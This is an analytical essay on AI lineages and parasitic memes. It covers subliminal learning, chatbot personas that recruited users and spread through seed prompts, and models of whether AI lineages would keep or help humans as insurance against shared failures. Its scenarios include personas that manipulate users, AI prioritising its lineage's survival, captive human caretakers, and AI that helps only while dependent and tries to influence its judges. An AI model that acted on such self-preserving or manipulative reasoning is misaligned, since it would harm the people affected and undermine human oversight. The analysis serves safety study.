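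Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is even between identical models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when training all the weights, though in a far smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that a trait may appear only when the model is given the instructions used in training. One student model named wolves about 50% of the time with those instructions but only 13% of the time with none, close to the 9% of an untrained model. Two agents with identical weights but different text files could therefore differ in whether they show an acquired trait.

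Subliminal learning also requires training. An agent that only reads another agent's numbers can't acquire a trait this way, because reading doesn't change its weights. The risk is greatest for a company that trains each new model on the outputs of its relatives. Harmful text can spread more widely, because a model may act on an instruction it reads and pass it on to other models without any training.

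### Chatbot personas that recruit people

A group of chatbot personas from 2025 are the best-documented candidates for memes that spread through both models and people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who came to believe they had "awakened" a being inside their chatbot. The personas shared a quasi-religious interest in spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many users went on to post manifestos their chatbots had written, start online communities and campaign for AI rights.

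Two kinds of text could help a persona spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind. "Spores" are collections of text that define one persona, so a user can bring it back in a new conversation or on a different company's model. Some users also published material hoping that developers would train future models on it.

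Lopez found her cases by searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She avoided using AI in case it sabotaged the work. The pattern was almost absent before January 2025 and became common in April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, although most large models could sustain an existing persona. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors.

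This method can show that the personas existed and what they had in common, but not how many people they affected. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, and people who never posted about their chatbot couldn't appear in her sample. She also reports no comparison group, so her predictors may partly describe who posts in those communities.

Lopez calls a persona parasitic only when it harms the user, and she thinks most personas do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Others seemed harmless, and the effects she found ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. One reader objected that people who believe a chatbot is a suffering being will naturally try to help it, and that calling them hosts makes no more sense than explaining Christianity as a text that infects its readers, without asking what Christians believe. Lopez replies that an ant infected with a parasitic fungus would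 still be a host if it felt happy about it. A theory of how the personas spread does need to explain why people find them convincing, but a persona can still be parasitic when the user sincerely wants to help it.

### What parasitology predicts

In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Douglas tried to derive predictions from the comparison with parasites. Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying meme and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona may sincerely express friendliness, or even distress, and still help a harmful meme spread, so judging the danger would require looking at what the meme causes people and models to do.

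Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads. Suppose a mild AI persona keeps its user active for 200 days and recruits 0.01 new users a day, while a harmful one recruits 0.03 a day but its user breaks down after 40 days. Selection favours the mild persona, which gains 2 new users to the harmful one's 1.2. Now suppose their posts stay online and keep recruiting at the same rate for another 100 days. The mild persona then gains 3 users and the harmful one 4.2. Douglas therefore expects private relationships to favour personas that do little harm, and public posts or training data to favour more harmful ones. If a meme passes directly between AI systems, selection no longer favours memes that avoid harming people.

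Douglas made four predictions:

- Within about a year, distinct strains should appear that specialise in different ways of spreading. If the personas still looked equally uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.
- Behaviours that help transmission, such as spreading seeds, should persist, while decorations such as spirals should be more likely to change.
- If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade the countermeasures should appear within months.
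- The harm should become more unequal, with many mild cases, some severe ones and fewer in between.

The first prediction is the easiest to test, but a uniform population in late 2026 would have more than one explanation. If a persona takes a week to spread from one user to the next, there would be only about 40 generations between February and late November. Douglas acknowledges that this may be too few if the personas remain rare. A fair test would need samples collected the same way at different dates, with a record of how each persona reached its user. Lopez's cases are a poor baseline because she selected them for their similarity.

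Douglas also gives reasons why biology may mislead here. Memes can mix more freely than the genes of most parasites, every few months companies replace the models that carry them, and an AI system may plan how to spread a message instead of waiting for selection to improve it.

### Did the wave come from one model?

A commenter on Douglas's essay argued that the personas came from GPT-4o itself and that the seeds and spores had no real effect. On this account, training had rewarded the model for pleasing its users, and vaguely spiritual talk pleased some of them very much. The commenter's main evidence is that new cases stopped forming in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

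The timing fits this, as Lopez saw a marked decline from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company restored it within days. She also observed that the main themes seemed to have arisen independently in most cases. This weakens the case for evolution because it suggests that the personas' similarities came from their shared model rather than from descent.

GPT-4o wasn't the only possible carrier. Users moved personas to other models, some seeds worked on GPT-5, and one of Lopez's cases apparently involved only DeepSeek. New cases also appeared after GPT-4o's withdrawal.

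Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose each affected user's posts lead six people to try a seed, half of the attempts produce a persona, and a fifth of the people who get a persona start posting too. Each affected user then leads to 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 others. If GPT-4o starts 1,000 cases by itself, these lead to another 600, then 360, and about 1,500 further cases in all before the spread stops. Most cases would then come from copying, but the spread would still die out once GPT-4o stopped starting new ones. If two-fifths of the people who get a persona started posting, each affected user would lead to 1.2 others, and the personas could keep spreading without GPT-4o.

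Nobody seems to have measured these rates. There is also little evidence that the decline has continued. A follow-up in December 2025 found about half of a set of earlier cases still active, and in 2026 a moderator of one Reddit forum had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Posts on one forum can decline because moderators remove them or users move elsewhere, and private chats are not publicly visible.

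### Weaknesses shared with relatives, other models and people

The evidence suggests that how widely a parasite can spread depends on what it exploits.

| What the parasite exploits | Copies of one model | Different language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of a trait in unrelated training data | Often strong | Usually weak | No known route |
| Mistaken beliefs | Nearly all shared | Often shared | Sometimes shared |
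| A tendency to follow written instructions | Shared | Often shared | Must persuade the reader |
| The appeal of a persona | Shared | Most large models can sustain one | Shared by some users |

A lineage could gain some protection by varying the text files of its copies, but this wouldn't help against flaws in the weights that appear under any instructions. Switching to another company's model would remove some of those flaws, but Douglas notes that text that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others too.

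People probably share fewer weaknesses with any model than models share with each other. A number sequence can't make a person love owls, and a person who reads a command doesn't usually carry it out. People's responses also vary more. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different language models gave much more similar answers than different people did. But models learn from human writing, so people and models share some errors, and some forms of persuasion work on both.

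The personas use people as a second host, much as the liver fluke needs both an ant and a sheep, so a change in either host can stop the spread. In the example with six readers, the spread would halve if developers made their models half as likely to produce the persona, or if users became half as likely to post about it. But even if a company restores every copy to its original weights and deletes its memory, a user who has saved a spore can bring the persona back the same day. Keeping people around could therefore protect AI lineages only against parasites that people don't carry.

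## Would keeping humans protect AI lineages from shared parasites and memes?

An AI lineage might have a selfish reason to keep humans if people stayed unharmed when a parasite or harmful meme disabled AI systems. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Reconstructed from related ones, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems share many weaknesses, so one parasite or meme could disable most of them together.
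2. Humans work differently, so much of what disables AI would spare them.
3. The surviving humans could notice that something was wrong, or restore the AI systems afterwards.
4. A lineage that keeps humans is therefore less likely to die out.

A lineage that plans could act on this reasoning. Selection might lead to the same result without planning if lineages that had no humans died out more often.

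Earlier writers have described humans as a backup for machines. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reportedly told an interviewer that people would be a kind of backup system, because they would build machines again if all the machines disappeared. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody imagines a superintelligent AI that keeps people as caretakers because they might survive and improvise repairs if a solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a global malfunction disabled its electronics. But A. Nobody considers this scenario unlikely and concedes that the AI could probably design something better.

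The evidence for shared weaknesses is good, especially among copies of one model. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one math problem in September 2026. A fault in something they all shared could have stopped all of them. The later steps of the argument are much less certain.

### Mixed rice fields

The best-known evidence that mixing different hosts can control a disease comes from a large field trial in Yunnan, China. Youyong Zhu and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2000, and Berkelaar (2004) describes its method. Farmers there mostly grew hybrid rice, which resists a fungal disease called rice blast. They planted only tiny plots of glutinous rice, which sells for more but catches the disease easily. In the trial, they alternated one row of glutinous rice with four rows of hybrid rice, and kept single-variety fields for comparison.

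In the mixed fields, blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe and the rice yielded 89% more, according to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trial. The hybrid rice yielded as much as before. By the end of the second year, the farmers had stopped using fungicides. *Feet of clay* reports that the method spread from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002.

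Zhu and colleagues suggested several reasons. The fungus spreads through airborne spores, which had further to travel between susceptible plants in mixed fields. Glutinous rice is also taller than the hybrid, so conditions around it were probably less favourable to the fungus. No single strain of the fungus dominated the mixed fields, while one or a few strains dominated the unmixed ones.

Most mixtures help less than this. Song (2024), in *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice*, combined 1,255 observations from 38 publications. On average, mixing varieties reduced the odds of disease by 80% in susceptible glutinous rice and by 34% in the more resistant hybrids. *Cultivar mixtures increase crop yields and temporal yield stability globally* reports average yield gains of 16.1% for rice and 3.8% across twelve crops. Some of the combinations Zhu and colleagues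 identified didn't control the disease at all.

In Song's data, hybrid rice grown in a mixture yielded 6% more than hybrid rice grown alone where disease affected all of the unmixed crop, but 8% less where the unmixed crop was healthy. An AI lineage that kept humans as protection would likewise lose something by keeping them when no parasite or meme was spreading.

The trial supports only part of the argument about humans. The hybrid rice slowed the disease by standing between susceptible plants. People would slow a harmful text in this way only if AI agents had to communicate through them, and agents can usually communicate directly. The trial also provides no evidence about whether people would restore affected AI systems, because the resistant rice played no similar role for neighbouring plants.

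### When diversity increases disease

Ecologists call it a dilution effect when diversity reduces disease and an amplification effect when diversity increases it. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, analysed 102 studies of diversity within host species. In experiments, diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and 20% in other hosts. In natural populations, they found no consistent relationship. This may be partly because parasites can create diversity by attacking the most common types, so heavily infected populations may also be diverse.

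Diversity's effect on disease can reverse within the same field. In *The effect of diversity on disease reverses from dilution to amplification*, Strauss, Hobbie and colleagues (2024) studied a fungus that infects big bluestem, a prairie grass. In 1999, the disease was worse where the grass grew alone, but by 2019 it was worse where the grass grew among other species. The best explanation was that more big bluestem meant more disease in both years, and the grass was at first most abundant in the unmixed plots but later in the mixed ones.

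Results like this suggest examining how each added host affects the parasite instead of counting kinds of host. In *Beyond Species Richness*, Wang, Matson and de Boer (2025) conclude that disease risk rises when a community gains species that pass the disease on and falls when it gains species that don't. They cite an evaluation of 69 human parasites that found a dilution effect in only 12% of them.

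Hosts tend to be better protected from parasites when their neighbours are distant relatives rather than close ones. *The more, the healthier* (Keesing and Ostfeld, 2024) discusses a study of 60 pests and diseases in more than 25,000 American forest plots. Damage was generally less common in diverse forests, and the effect was stronger where the surrounding trees were distantly related to a pest's usual hosts. This favours humans over a second language model as protection, because humans are about as distant from language models as any host that shares their language could be.

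But distance helps only against specialised parasites. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) reanalysed 211 comparisons in animals and bacteria, and found that diversity within a host species seemed to protect it only from parasites that infect that one species. Keeping humans might therefore protect AI lineages well against a text that exploits a quirk of one model's weights, but poorly against a false belief that persuades both people and AI.

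### What the protection would be worth

A simple calculation shows how much the difference between humans and AI could matter. Suppose an AI lineage and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. When the lineage fails, there is a chance $s$ that the same cause also disables the backup. Otherwise, the backup still has its ordinary 1% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is

$$P = 0.01 \times \left[s + (1-s) \times 0.01\right]$$

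Suppose $s$ is 30% if the backup is a second AI and 2% if it is humans. The table also assumes that a working backup always restores the lineage and that chance events are independent from year to year.

| Backup | Chance of losing the lineage in a year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Second AI | 0.31% | 74% | 5% |
| Humans | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |

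Adding more AI systems of the same kind would hardly help. If 30% of failures affect all of them, the yearly risk can't fall below 0.3%, no matter how many there are.

How much a lineage should pay for humans depends on what it is trying to achieve. Suppose that a failure nobody repairs leaves one member in a thousand. If the lineage cares only about its average size, choosing humans over the second AI is worth about 0.28% of its size each year, roughly the difference between the two risks. If it cares about its long-run growth rate, large losses count for much more, because the lineage has to grow back from a small remnant. The gain in growth is then

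$$(0.00307 - 0.00030) \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9% a year. A lineage maximiser would therefore pay nearly seven times as much for the same protection.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed 2%. People don't share an AI system's weights, but they may come to depend on AI for food, electricity and medicine. A parasite that disabled the AI could then disable them too, without affecting a human mind. If 20% of AI failures also left people unable to help, humans would be worth only 0.7% a year more than the second AI, and at 30% they would be worth no more than the second AI.

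Whether 1.9% would be enough to sustain humanity depends on where the AI gets its resources. An AI that drew energy from across the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up very little, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI confined to Earth would have to give up a much larger share of its resources. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* points out that people need oxygen and organic food, while machines don't. This reduces competition for some resources, but AI also wouldn't need to look after the air or the soil for its own sake.

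Selection may remove protection when threats are rare, even if the protection does more good than harm in the long run. Some aphids carry a bacterium that protects them against parasitic wasps but also harms them. *Parasitoid species diversity has no effect on protective symbiont diversity* describes an experiment in which selection acted strongly against the bacterium even where one of the wasps it protects against was present. *Cheaper is not always worse* notes that only a moderate share of aphids in nature carry the bacterium, possibly because of such harm.

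AI lineages could face the same problem. Suppose keeping humans lowers a lineage's annual growth rate by one percentage point, while a rival that starts at the same size relies on a second AI that doesn't slow its growth. The rival has a 74% chance of getting through a century without an unrepaired failure, and if it does, it will be about 2.7 times as large. Most observers would therefore see the rival winning, even though the lineage that keeps humans has the higher long-run growth rate. A lineage that plans could avoid being misled by this if it had a good estimate of the risk. Keeping humans also gives a lineage no selective advantage over its rivals if people would restore every lineage alike, as Lo and Zhao point out.

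### Cheaper substitutes

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the general idea that AI will need people. It argues that even if varied perspectives would help a superintelligence, the AI could design minds far more diverse than human ones and run them on much less energy. It also notes that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone.

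The chess example has little bearing on protection against shared failures. A backup matters only when the main system has stopped working, so it can perform worse than that system as long as the same failure doesn't disable it too.

The point about designed minds is much stronger. If a deliberately different AI shared only 10% of the lineage's failures instead of 30%, the risk of losing both would be 0.11% a year. Humans would be worth about 0.5% a year more than this AI, down from 1.9%. If the AI shared only 2% of the lineage's failures, humans would be worth no more than it.

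It may be hard to know when a designed mind is different enough. Differences in architecture and developer have not prevented today's models from making similar mistakes, and nobody can test a new design against parasites that don't exist yet. One designer might also build the same blind spot into every mind. Human brains have an advantage here because no AI designed them. But a superintelligence should be much better than current developers at finding hidden similarities, so these difficulties give it a reason to be cautious about replacing humans but don't prove that it couldn't.

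Some substitutes for humans don't need minds. A lineage could keep copies of its weights and text files in a vault with no network connection. A stored copy processes no input, so no meme can influence it. A short program could compare the running weights with the stored copy and restore them from it if they differed. The program would have no beliefs for a parasite to exploit, and it would need almost no resources.

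These simple defences have gaps. Comparing weights would reveal tampering, but not a flaw that was in the weights from the beginning. It wouldn't reveal a harmful passage in an agent's notes either, because the notes are supposed to change. If the parasite was still circulating, the restored copy would be as vulnerable to it as the original, so something would have to work out what had gone wrong and change the copy before restarting it. Humans might be able to do this, but so might a sufficiently different AI.

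### Could humans restore an AI lineage?

People routinely restore AI systems today. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it, the company still had the weights, data centres and engineers it needed. Nobody appears to have tested whether people could restore AI systems after losing most of their working AI. Doing so would be harder if AI had been running the power grid and chip factories for decades.

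Vinge's version of the argument has another gap, because people who had to rebuild AI from nothing would create a new lineage. The old one would still be extinct, unless anything shaped by the same human culture counts as its descendant. An AI that wanted its lineage to continue would therefore need to store its weights where people could find them. Humans could then diagnose the problem and restart the stored copy, but they couldn't substitute for it.

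In the calculation above, unharmed humans always restored the lineage. If they succeed only half the time, the yearly risk of losing the lineage rises from 0.03% to 0.51%, which is worse than the 0.31% with a second AI. To do as well as a second AI that always succeeds, humans would need about a 71% chance of success, and that chance depends on whether they are willing as well as able. If they were able to restore the lineage 90% of the time and willing 70% of the time, their overall chance would be 63%, which is below the 71% needed.

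However, a lineage doesn't have to choose between the two, and A. Nobody expects an AI that kept human caretakers to have its own repair systems as well. If humans succeeded in half the cases where both AI systems had failed, they would cut the risk from 0.31% to about 0.16%. By the same growth calculation as before, this would be worth about 1% a year. Even unreliable humans could therefore be worth keeping if they used few resources and nothing else covered the failures that all AI systems share.

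### Humans as carriers

People can also spread what harms AI. Grey squirrels, which people introduced to Britain from North America, show how a host that doesn't fall ill can endanger one that does. Many grey squirrels carry the squirrelpox virus but rarely show symptoms, according to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*. When the virus passes to Britain's native red squirrels, few survive. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* cites modelling in which grey squirrels replace red ones up to 25 times faster when the greys carry the virus.

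Humans could carry an AI parasite without falling ill and pass it back to AIs, much as grey squirrels carry squirrelpox and infect red squirrels. Users who save chatbot personas and later revive them may already be doing this. The differences between people and AIs that let people survive the parasite may therefore also let them keep it in circulation. Keeping humans would protect a lineage only if they neither fell ill nor passed the parasite on.

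People could do some harm of this kind and still be worth keeping. Suppose a repaired failure halves the lineage and an unrepaired one leaves only a thousandth of it. With the earlier figures, and if both backups took the same resources to keep, humans would be a better backup than the second AI until their presence made AI failures about three times as frequent. Above that rate, the lineage would do better without them, even if they restored it every time they could.

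A lineage that recognised this danger might isolate people instead of removing them. Isolated people couldn't pass on harmful texts and would be less likely to be influenced by them. They could still help with restoration, but they would lose most of their value for detecting problems early, because that requires seeing what AI systems write and do.

It is also uncertain how memes that spread only among AI systems would affect people. A commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* asks why memes that no longer depend on a group's brains would evolve to be as harmful to that group as possible, rather than simply indifferent to it. The objection is fair, because harming people would not help such memes spread, but neither would avoiding harm. A meme that made AI systems divert electricity to copying could leave hospitals without power, even though it had never been selected for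 harming anyone.

### How many humans, and on what terms?

Under this argument, an AI has no reason to keep more people than it needs for protection. Suppose that an isolated settlement of 10,000 people has a 50% chance of restoring a failed lineage, and that settlements succeed or fail independently. With ten settlements, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. Those settlements would hold 100,000 people, about one in 80,000 of those alive today, and keeping the rest of humanity would add almost nothing to the lineage's safety.

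The number would be larger if restoration required making new computer chips, because that depends on many specialised industries and the people who supply them. It would be smaller if the AI left simple instructions and spare machines. A capable AI would have good reason to leave these, since restoration would then take fewer resources and be more reliable.

According to A. Nobody, the AI would keep the caretakers under tight control. It would keep their numbers low to save resources and reduce the risk of rebellion, and would probably not let them have children freely. It might also raise them to believe that life without it would be chaos. Even these controls might not be enough, A. Nobody suspects, because an AI that tolerated no risk at all could decide that a small chance of rebellion outweighed the benefit of a backup.

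People are useful as a backup because they can improvise when something unexpected happens, and A. Nobody acknowledges that caretakers with too little autonomy could become useless in an emergency. The AI would therefore have some reason to leave them able to think for themselves. It would also have a reason to keep them comfortable, since people who relied on the AI for a pleasant life would want to repair it. But an AI could keep a few thousand people captive, comfortable and able to improvise, while letting everyone else die.

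## Would depending on humans lead AI lineages to treat them well?

Lo and Zhao built a model to examine Samuel Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people. In the model, even an AI lineage that depends on people gains from helping them only if people can tell which AI systems have helped them and do more for those systems than for others.

### Failure and rescue in the model

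In Lo and Zhao's model, the individual is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which might last from three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful. A self-directed instance uses all the resources it earns to make more instances. A helpful instance (Lo and Zhao call it "aligned") gives up a share $c$ of those resources to provide people with a service, such as public health work. "Helpful" refers only to an instance's behavior, not its motives. The inherited trait is $f$, the share of a lineage's instances that are helpful.

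Each generation has a probability $p$ of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance leaves offspring only if people or the lineage's own repair systems restore it. People restore a helpful instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so they never make a mistake at $s = 1$ and treat both kinds alike at $s = 0.5$. An instance that people restore leaves $h_H$ offspring. The repair systems add $h_A$ offspring for every instance, helpful or self-directed. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves $m$ offspring.

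| Average offspring | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1-c)$ |
| Self-directed instance | $(1-s) h_H + h_A$ | $m$ |

### Why shared benefits can't favour helpfulness

Suppose a lineage keeps hospitals running, and the healthier population then restores 20% more AI instances after each shock. If people restore every lineage alike, the helpful lineage and its self-directed rival both gain 20%, but only the helpful one puts resources into the hospitals. If that work means it makes 10% fewer copies, the rival grows relative to it by a factor of 1.11 in each normal generation, and nearly 3 over ten.

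This happens however much AI needs people. At $s = 0.5$, the table's two entries for a shock are identical, so helping only puts an instance at a disadvantage. Even if both lineages would die out without people, selection would still favour the one that did less for them.

When restoration is targeted, a helpful instance leaves $(2s-1)h_H$ more offspring after a shock than a self-directed one. Helping acts as insurance, because it slightly reduces the lineage's growth in normal generations but helps it survive shocks that would otherwise destroy most of it. Lo and Zhao write $r$ for $2s-1$ and compare it to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks thought kin selection would not protect people, but accurate targeting can favor helping in the same way that relatedness does.

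### The favoured share of helpful behaviour

A lineage in which a share $f$ of instances help has the long-run growth rate

$$G(f) = p \ln\left[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\right] + (1-p)\ln\left[m(1-cf)\right]$$

More help raises the first term and lowers the second. The best share is where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{p\, r h_H}{(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-cf}$$

Solving for $f$ gives

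$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{r}$$

If the result is negative, selection favours no help, and if it is above 1, every instance helps. The term $p/c$ is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping requires little sacrifice. The formula subtracts from this the restoration that self-directed instances receive because of human mistakes, and then the lineage's ability to restore itself. The normal growth factor $m$ cancels out, so how fast a lineage grows does not affect how much help selection favours.

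Setting $f^*$ to zero gives the two thresholds. Selection favours some helpfulness only if human accuracy exceeds

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)c\,(1 + h_A/h_H) + p}{(1-p)c + 2p}$$

or equivalently, for a given accuracy, if the lineage's self-recovery as a fraction of human capacity stays below

$$\left(\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)_{\max} = \frac{r p}{(1-p)c} - (1-s)$$

Suppose the chance of a shock is 2% per generation and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people target perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, the favoured share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. At 90% accuracy, human mistakes reduce it by 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 12.25 percentage points, to 7.75%. Below about 85.5% accuracy, it is zero. With perfect targeting, helpfulness disappears once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of human capacity. The table shows the combined effect of human mistakes and self-recovery.

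| Accuracy of targeting | No self-recovery | Self-recovery at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.75% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A 2% chance per generation means one shock every 12 to 50 years, depending on how long a generation lasts. Nobody has a record of such shocks from which to estimate the chance. If it were 1%, the favoured share would fall to 10% with perfect targeting and to zero with 90% accuracy. More reliable data centres would make shocks rarer and so weaken a lineage's reason to help people.

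Ninety per cent accuracy may also be hard to reach. People would have to judge whether an AI system had benefited them, and they may restore the systems they like rather than the ones that helped them. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o even though most of the parasitic personas had started with it.

### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward helpful AI with hardware, data or money when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a rewarded instance produces extra offspring equal to a fraction $B$ of its normal output. If people make the same mistakes as before, a helpful instance gains $rB$ more on average than a self-directed one. When $rB$ is at least $c$, helping does not reduce an instance's expected output even in normal generations, and selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps.

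In the example with 90% accuracy, a reward of 5% raises the favoured share from 7.75% to about 21%. A reward of 10% raises it to 89%, and 12.5% is enough for all instances to help. Rewards have a much larger effect than restoration here because they arrive in 98% of generations instead of 2%. This supports Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people could motivate AI with contracts, as long as they can check the work and afford to keep paying. A fixed budget would buy less helpfulness as the number of AI instances grew.

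### If all copies act together

The favoured shares above assume that each instance chooses independently, so that about a fifth of a lineage can help while the rest work on growth. Lo and Zhao also work out what happens if all instances of a lineage take the same action in any one generation. The lineage then can't spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping.

The conditions for helping become far stricter. With a 2% chance of a shock, a 10% loss from helping and no rewards, people's targeting would need to be more than 99.4% accurate, compared with 85.5% for independent instances. Under perfect targeting, self-recovery would have to stay below 0.6% of human capacity, compared with 20%. But if a lineage met these conditions, all of its instances would help instead of a fifth of them. Rewards that make up for the loss from helping work equally well in both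 cases.

Real lineages probably fall between these extremes. Copies of one model respond alike to the same instructions, but agents working for different customers have different instructions.

### How dependence erodes

A lineage can protect itself against shocks by helping people or by building its own repair systems. Both take resources away from growth. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shock has a 5% chance of occurring, helping takes 10% of the lineage's output, and people target restoration with 95% accuracy. For each 1% of output it uses to help people, the lineage then receives extra restoration equal to 9% of full human capacity.

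If the same 1% yields less than that when put into repair systems, the favoured lineage has about 45% of its instances helping people and builds no repair systems. If it yields even slightly more, no instances help. The lineage gives up about 4.5% of its output for protection in both cases, but people receive none of it in the second. The switch is abrupt because, in the model, every extra unit of investment adds the same amount of self-recovery. If the first backups needed little investment and later ones needed much more, a lineage might do best by combining help for people with repair systems.

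Dependence can also weaken without any new technology if the AI population grows while people can restore only a fixed total number of instances. In the 2% and 10% example, with perfect targeting, a lineage whose self-recovery equals 2% of the human help available per instance has a favoured share of 18%. If the AI population grows tenfold, each instance can expect only a tenth as much human help, so self-recovery equals 20% of that help and the favoured share falls to 0.4%.

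Lo and Zhao prove that this loss becomes permanent if self-directed AI can grow on average without human help. If it can't, shocks repeatedly shrink the AI population, so each remaining instance can expect more help from people, and helpfulness may return. Dilution also depends on the kind of help AI needs, because engineers can repair only a limited number of machines, while a software patch can restore any number of instances.

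People may also stop targeting their help, because those who leave others to check which AI systems deserve it still benefit from the resulting behaviour. Lo and Zhao model two inherited types of human, one that targets help and one that gives it at random. If the targeting type is 95% accurate, 79% of people must belong to it for overall accuracy to reach the 85.5% needed in the main example.

If people who target and people who don't benefit equally from helpful AI, those who target bear an extra burden and eventually disappear. Targeting can spread if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once it is common enough to have made AI helpful. This part of the model is the least realistic as a forecast, because inherited human traits change over many generations of 25 to 30 years each, while AI may change within months. But the underlying problem would exist at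 any speed. A public agency that checked AI systems and paid for the work from taxes could solve it within one country, though countries might still leave the work to each other.

Similarly, direct human control works only if people can still manage without the AI they want to restrict. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, people who stay independent of AI have 30% fewer children in normal times, but only they have children when AI fails. Restrictions hold back self-directed AI only if at least 40% of people are independent. If each of the 50 AI generations in a human generation has a 1% chance of failure, that is enough to keep everyone independent. At 0.2%, the favoured share of independent people falls to about 32%, which is too low, so more reliable AI again makes the outcome worse.

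Selection may take a long time to undo the effects of control. Lo and Zhao simulated lineages bred for helpfulness under penalties and rewards, then removed both but kept targeted restoration. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average helpful share over the first human generation was at least 87% in all three cases, but the share would eventually fall to 48%, 38% and 20%. People judging by the first few decades would therefore have greatly overestimated how helpful the lineages would remain.

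### Would the favoured share be enough for humans?

The share of helpfulness that is best for an AI lineage may be too small for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each helpful instance raises human population growth, each self-directed one lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share exceeds

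$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit from helpful activity and $\beta_-$ the harm from self-directed activity. A favoured share of 20% is therefore enough only if a helpful instance does more than four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm. At 7.75%, it would have to do about twelve times as much good. If AI's influence has an upper limit, humanity's own growth can offset some of the harm and the required share is lower.

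Lo and Zhao assume in their model that self-directed AI harms people, but they give no separate evidence for this. If such AI ignored people and used resources that people didn't need, it might do little harm, and then even a small share of helpful AI would be enough.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of assumptions, with shock probabilities from 0.1% to 5%, costs from 2% to 50%, no rewards and no self-recovery. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9% of them, and enough for human survival in 2.4%. Rewards of 20% raised the second figure to 36.4%. Combining more favourable ranges for shocks, cost, accuracy and the required share raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because they chose the ranges for illustration.

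The size of the human population can also matter, because more people can restore more AI, which makes helping them more valuable. More helpful AI then allows the population to grow. If AI can grow without people, a shrinking population makes helping less valuable, and less helpful AI shrinks the population further. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this feedback from the same starting point, and in 52% of them helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations. In one of those runs, five shocks slowed the growth of AI during the first human generation. In another run, where helpfulness didn't pass that level, there was only one shock, AI multiplied faster, and the human population declined towards zero.

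In the model, people have some protection if AI can't restore itself at all. As the human population falls, people can restore less AI, so shocks cut the AI population back and its harmful influence shrinks. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then can't decline to zero. In their simulation of this case, both populations fell and later recovered, so people can still suffer a long decline even when AI depends on them completely.

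Lo and Zhao list several limits of their work. Most of their results assume that AI immediately adopts the behaviour that selection favours, although their own simulations show long delays. Real lineages might coordinate, face different risks at the same time, or evolve under selection by companies rather than by growth alone. The model uses a simple formula for human population growth instead of deriving it from production and resource use, and it leaves out most of what human institutions do. It also leaves out AI that foresees the pressures on it and tries to influence the people who judge it. Such an AI might help people as long as it needed them, while building the means to do without them.

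### How long will AI need human labour?

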